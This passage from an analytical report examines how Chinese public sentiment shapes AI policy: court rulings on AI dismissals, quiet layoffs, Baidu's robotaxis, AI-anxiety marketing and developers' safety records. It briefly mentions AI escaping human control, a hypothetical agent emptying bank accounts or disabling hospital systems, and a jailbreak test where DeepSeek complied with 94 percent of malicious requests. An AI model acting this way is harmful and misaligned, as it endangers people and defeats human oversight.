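If public opinion were the main influence, the most worried groups would get the most protection. If officials mainly feared unrest, protection would go first to people who could easily organise, such as drivers and factory workers, rather than to office workers, who are scattered across many companies and usually lose their jobs a few at a time. The October guidelines' special caution about labour-intensive industries fits the second explanation, but it may also simply reflect that these industries employ many people with little savings or education.

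Flexible workers complicate the comparison because they were the more worried group in the Tencent and Fudan survey and have also shown that they can organise. The court cases do not fit either explanation especially well, since Liu, Zhou and Wei all did skilled work with computers and do not seem to have threatened any protest. But courts can only rule on disputes brought to them, so the authorities' decision to publicise these cases is better evidence of their priorities than the identity of the workers.

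Official language suggests a fear of unrest. The October guidelines add AI to the government's existing system for preventing large-scale unemployment and call for joint responses to labour conflicts. *有效减缓人工智能应用就业替代影响* (2026), by a Renmin University professor in China Education Daily, warns more bluntly that letting AI replace workers unchecked would cause unemployment that society could not bear and create huge resistance to development. The concern is partly for workers and partly about how their anger would affect the government's plans.

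Some of the response also aims to calm people rather than protect their jobs. Science and Technology Daily told online platforms to stop promoting the message that people who do not use AI will fall behind. In Beijing Daily's *防范对劳动力市场产生短期巨大冲击* (2026), the economist Zhang Jie says there is no need to magnify anxiety about being replaced, because China can manage both the technology and its effects on employment. A government that feared unrest could reduce the danger either by protecting jobs or by persuading people to worry less, while one that simply wanted to follow public opinion would have less reason to calm it.

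However, officials do not rely only on the public for information. Semafor cites a Wall Street Journal report that a vice premier was "shaken" when some of China's largest employers warned him in 2025 about AI's potential effect on their workforces. Sheehan had separately heard a rumour that Vice Premier He Lifeng was worried and had commissioned a study. Both accounts may refer to the same person. If they are accurate, at least one senior leader was responding to employers' forecasts and might have acted even without complaints online.

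This evidence suggests that public feeling influences which problems officials treat as urgent, while officials choose the remedy. Wuhan's taxi drivers wanted limits on robotaxis and got a temporary freeze. Workers dismissed because of AI got a better chance of compensation, but no general right to keep their jobs. Researchers could test this better with complaints from many cities, by comparing places with similar job losses but different amounts of protest and checking which local governments restricted AI first. They would have to account for censorship, since the cities that hide protests best might appear to have none.

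### Catastrophic risk has no complainants

This route to policy depends on someone who can describe a harm they have already suffered. Liu could show an arbitrator a lost job and a contract, but nobody can bring a similar case over the risk that a future AI system will escape human control.

If an AI agent caused a smaller accident, such as emptying people's bank accounts or shutting down a hospital's computers, the victims could complain, and regulators might respond as they did to AI companions. Rules that made agents easier to stop could also reduce the risk of a more serious loss of control. But regulating only after people are harmed is badly suited to catastrophic risk, because the damage from the first catastrophe could be too large to reverse.

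Measures to protect jobs are unlikely to address catastrophic risk. They slow the use of AI in workplaces, but some of the most dangerous systems might cause harm before they replace any workers. If a laboratory trained a model that helps people make biological weapons and no one lost a job, an employment risk assessment would not detect the danger.

The employers' warning to the vice premier suggests a more promising way to alert leaders to catastrophic risk, since it apparently got a leader's attention before any large layoffs. Scientists such as Andrew Yao and Xue Lan also have access to the government and can warn it privately about catastrophic risk. Their case is harder to make than the employers', because employers know their own staff and can estimate how many they might replace. Without public pressure, the scientists' influence depends on whether leaders believe them and are willing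 to accept the drawbacks of acting early.

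## What public sentiment asks of Chinese AI developers and employers

Public feeling reaches Chinese companies mainly through officials. Customers and investors also have influence, but customers mostly want cheap tools that work, and investors want profit. Employees have few ways to act together. Official pressure over jobs has affected how companies cut staff, though perhaps not how many. Only a small circle of specialists outside the state presses developers on catastrophic risk.

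### How public feeling reaches a company

Customers have the most power over faults they can notice. A dissatisfied user can easily switch to another free model or give up a tool, as many did with OpenClaw. But users can't tell from using a chatbot whether it would help someone else make a biological weapon.

Employees can bring individual cases but can hardly bargain as a group. ChinaTalk notes that an attempt to form an independent union in Shenzhen in 2018 ended with people in jail. The official union federation now offers AI training and an app with a legal assistant trained on thousands of labour documents and disputes. The app may help someone who has already lost a job, but it gives workers no say in whether their employer adopts AI.

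Investors often push against workers' interests, as the rise in Baidu's shares after the Wuhan taxi company's complaint suggests.

Officials have the most power because they grant permits, inspect companies and decide which layoffs become a political problem. According to Semafor, Beijing has warned companies not to cut jobs because of AI. A senior manager at a large financial technology company told Reuters that private firms would have to accept "some level of inefficiency" to avoid mass layoffs that might threaten social stability.

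### How employers have cut staff since the rulings

That manager's comment appears in *China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs in AI adoption*, a June 2026 Reuters report carried by The Daily Herald and based on interviews with nine workers in technology, entertainment and advertising. They described small cuts meant to avoid government attention. A contractor at a large internet company in Hangzhou said the company began quietly dismissing contractors in March, after ordering staff to use AI tools, and also reduced graduate hiring. An engineer in Alibaba's cloud division expected gradual cuts and unfilled vacancies rather than one mass layoff.

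The law gives companies a reason to cut jobs in small steps. Under the Labour Contract Law, they must consult staff and report their plan to the labour bureau before dismissing 20 or more people, or 10 percent of their workforce. Reuters says the larger cuts need government approval, but the law requires only consultation and a report. A company that loses a few people each month through expired contracts and resignations can avoid this procedure.

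Contractors also cost less to let go. For regular staff, employers typically pay 16 percent of wages into pensions, 6 percent into medical insurance and 5 to 12 percent into a housing fund, according to ChinaTalk. These contributions add 27 to 34 percent on top of each employee's wages, which encourages companies to use outsourcing, interns and AI.

An October 2026 commentary on the business site 虎嗅网 describes a new approach to cutting jobs, "don't lay off, only freeze". When someone leaves, the manager waits three months while the remaining team covers the work with AI. If nothing goes wrong, the job usually disappears for good. A human resources employee at an internet company said their department had left three posts unfilled in this way in 2026. The commentary argues that dismissing someone means paying compensation and possibly facing a lawsuit, while not hiring creates only a management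 problem.

This shifts the burden from employees to people looking for work. The commentary describes a computer science graduate who applied to more than twenty companies and repeatedly heard at the final stage that the post was frozen. The rulings don't help applicants like this because they have no employment contract.

The rulings probably encouraged this behaviour but did not start it. The Hangzhou contractor's company began its cuts in March, a month before the Hangzhou court's decision, and a producer of short dramas told Reuters that she lost her job in February. The Beijing arbitration decision was already public by then, but a weak economy and cheaper AI tools gave companies other reasons to hire less.

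The financial deterrent also appears modest. In the Guangzhou case, the employer had already paid the designer, Wei, about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 yuan in place of a month's notice, according to the newspaper 南方都市报 (2026). The court ordered it to pay about 35,000 yuan more. If the notice payment was close to a month's salary, the extra sum was worth about four months of Wei's pay. A company that could replace Wei with AI would save that much in wages within half a year, though it would also face legal costs and bad publicity.

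It is harder to show that employers avoid naming AI as the reason. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that Wei's employer cited "major changes in objective circumstances". The Beijing employer used nearly the same words in its notice, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). This is weak evidence of concealment because the phrase comes from the law both companies relied on, and both later argued openly that AI had changed the job.

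*For China's tech workers, AI 'optimisation' sounds like 'unemployment'* (Chen, 2026) reports that technology companies have long used vague terms for layoffs, such as "optimisation" and "organisational restructuring", so the terms do not prove that AI was the cause. In May 2026, screenshots circulated online with the claim that Meituan would cut up to half of its product roles. The company denied it, but employees there and elsewhere described quieter cuts that had been under way for months.

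Wei's employer also replaced the post of graphic designer with a broader design role, which later counted against it in court. The employer said it had offered Wei the new job but could not prove it. Relabelling a job can therefore hurt an employer's case if the employer does not seriously offer the new position to the person in the old one.

There is less evidence of retraining, though companies do push their staff to use AI. A data engineer at a large technology company told Reuters that his manager had begun ranking employees by their use of tokens, the units of text that AI models process. The ranking would count toward performance reviews and promotion. It doesn't show whether employees have learned anything that would protect their jobs, and the engineer said he still felt closer to being replaced.

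Chan and Fu report that Chinese technology giants have cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. Nine interviews are too few to show how many of those cuts were made quietly, but they suggest that unemployment figures and court records both miss much of what is happening, particularly when companies stop hiring.

### Baidu's robotaxis since 2025

Baidu's robotaxi service, Apollo Go, recovered faster from the 2024 dispute over drivers' jobs than from a breakdown in 2026. After the authorities temporarily stopped it from adding vehicles and cities, the service grew quickly. Rides rose 212 percent in the third quarter of 2025, and by January 2026 it operated in 22 cities, according to the technology site DoNews. That month it received a permit to test driverless cars in Dubai and began commercial driverless service in Abu Dhabi.

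In August 2025 Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that each of its robotaxis in Wuhan was breaking even. 虎嗅网's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) explains that this meant fares covered a car's direct operating costs, not that the whole business made money.

On the evening of March 31, 2026, many of Baidu's robotaxis in Wuhan stopped in traffic, at least 100 of them according to the AI Incident Database. Police reported no injuries. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) describes several rear-end collisions and a passenger stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours. According to the article, the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and stopped where they were, as a safety rule required. Baidu had still not published the cause or its fixes by early September, according to FintecDaily (2026).

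Baidu suspended the service throughout Wuhan the next day. Regulators told robotaxi companies to inspect their own operations, and several slowed their expansion. Chinese authorities also stopped issuing robotaxi authorisations for several months and resumed in July, according to *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026). In June, officials completed a draft national standard that would require a car to handle a lost connection safely by itself. The standard would be mandatory, unlike most of the guidance on jobs.

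In August people could again book cars in three districts, 凤凰网科技 reports, though FintecDaily found that users in one of them waited a long time without getting a car. In November the city said Baidu was testing on roads in one district to prepare for a phased return to commercial service. Baidu left Wuhan out of the robotaxi update in its quarterly results that month. It emphasised Shenzhen, where driverless orders had risen about 170 percent from the previous quarter, and its total of 30 cities worldwide. The company had also begun road tests in London, according to TechNode's *China's Robotaxi enters London for first time* (2026).

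Baidu seems to have said little in public about drivers' jobs during these two years. This may be deliberate, since The Economist reports that city officials told the company to stop publicising its robotaxi figures after the 2024 dispute. Baidu's lawyers did respond to another kind of hostility, suing the operators of accounts that had posted videos claiming foreign capital controlled Apollo Go and accusing them of stirring up antagonism.

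The comparison suggests that officials react more strongly to a visible safety failure than to complaints about lost income. In 2024 they limited growth while the existing cars kept running, but in 2026 the whole Wuhan fleet stopped taking passengers. However, the earlier dispute may also have made Wuhan's officials more cautious about letting the cars return.

### Selling AI through the fear of falling behind

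Some businesses profit from AI anxiety. In 2023 Li Yizhou, an entrepreneur with a doctorate from Tsinghua, sold a beginners' AI course for 199 yuan. The press estimated his sales at roughly 50 million yuan. Platforms restricted his accounts and courses in early 2024 after buyers complained that the content was shallow. Short videos carried a similar pitch during the OpenClaw craze.

Larger companies gain from the same fear without having to frighten anyone. Tencent's free OpenClaw installations introduced people to a program that runs on paid cloud services and models. Elowen Wu, an economics graduate, told NPR that an internship at an AI start-up had made her feel that her AI skills were close to zero. She now listens to a podcast or watches a video about AI every day, because otherwise "you might be left behind".

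The state newspaper Science and Technology Daily has told online platforms to stop promoting this fear, but that alone is unlikely to achieve much. Platforms can remove the crudest sales videos, but managers send the same message when they rank staff by token use and tie promotions to the ranking. The government also sends it through its AI adoption targets and local grants for OpenClaw projects.

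### Who asks developers about catastrophic risk

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments drawn up by a state-backed industry alliance. They agreed to set up safety teams, have testers attack their models to find weaknesses, protect data and be more open about risks. The commitments do not require a company to define a level of danger at which it would stop. International commitments signed in Seoul in May 2024 include such thresholds, but Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the original signatories.

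Independent ratings of Chinese developers' safety practices have been poor. The Future of Life Institute, the American non-profit behind the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI development, asks experts to grade AI companies on safety. In its December 2025 index, Zhipu and DeepSeek received a D and Alibaba's cloud division a D-minus. Among American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI received a C-plus, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta and xAI a D. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent extinction or loss of control.

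These grades are a year old, and companies score higher for publishing information. Outsiders never see the safety assessments that Chinese companies submit to regulators, so the index may underrate some of their work. But much of that unseen work concerns political content rather than catastrophic risk.

Published tests give further reason for concern. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested DeepSeek's most secure model at the time with a common trick for getting around safeguards. The model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. The agency had a national interest in a result unfavourable to DeepSeek, but a gap that large is hard to dismiss, and anyone could download the model and repeat the test.

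The clearest domestic pressure comes from specialists. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework for managing severe risks, with thresholds for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. The laboratory then tested leading Chinese and foreign models. None crossed its "red lines", though most fell into a middle zone for their ability to persuade and manipulate people. The laboratory is state-backed, so Concordia is the better example of pressure from outside the state. It can advise companies and publish comparisons, but it has no public backing and cannot delay a model's release.

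### Whether a louder public would change developers

American developers face pressure from polls, campaigns and courts. Reuters links large AI-related job cuts at companies such as Meta to a wave of anti-AI populism in the West. Residents in many places have fought data centres. Lawsuits can also change products quickly. In August 2025 the parents of a teenager who died by suicide sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT, and the company introduced parental controls the following month.

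That pressure has done less to address catastrophic risk. Lawsuits require a victim, and most American campaigns concern children, jobs or data centres. Public concern probably helped California lawmakers pass a 2025 law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Even there, companies have to act because of the law rather than a loss of customers.

Public concern does not guarantee better safety practices. Meta and xAI face a much more worried public than Zhipu and DeepSeek do, but received the same grade. Still, a quiet public may let Chinese developers neglect safety. Their grades are low, and no company loses users for skipping a test for loss of control. Employers did change their behaviour once layoffs became a public issue, which supports this view.

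The other reading is that Chinese firms follow the regulator whatever the public thinks. They check their models for political content because the rules require it, not because users have asked them to. Baidu's return to Wuhan likewise depends on official approval. This reading seems to explain companies' day-to-day behavior better, though public opinion may still influence what regulators require.

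Employers' response to rulings against AI dismissals is a warning against relying on rules alone. Companies responded partly by freezing vacancies, which complied with the rulings but still removed the jobs. Developers could similarly meet a requirement for safety tests by choosing easy ones. Dismissed workers know they have lost their jobs and can complain, but the public would have no way of noticing if a developer ran a weak test for loss of control. Regulators would therefore need their own testers to check the results.
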